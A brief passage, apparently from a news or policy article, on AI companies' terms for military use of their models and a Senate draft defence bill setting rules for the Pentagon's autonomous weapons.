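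Neither company's reported terms limit how large an area a weapon searches or for how long. Anthropic refuses to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons at all, which keeps them out of situations they can't handle, but OpenAI's quick agreement suggests that another supplier can take Anthropic's place.

By October, the argument had moved to Congress, where the Senate's draft defence bill contained dozens of pages of detailed rules on the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and AI. Horowitz and Kahn complain that legislators are confusing the safety of frontier models with the control of weapons, most of which don't need such models. A statute could at least cover weapons regardless of who wrote their software, while a supplier's terms apply only to its own software.
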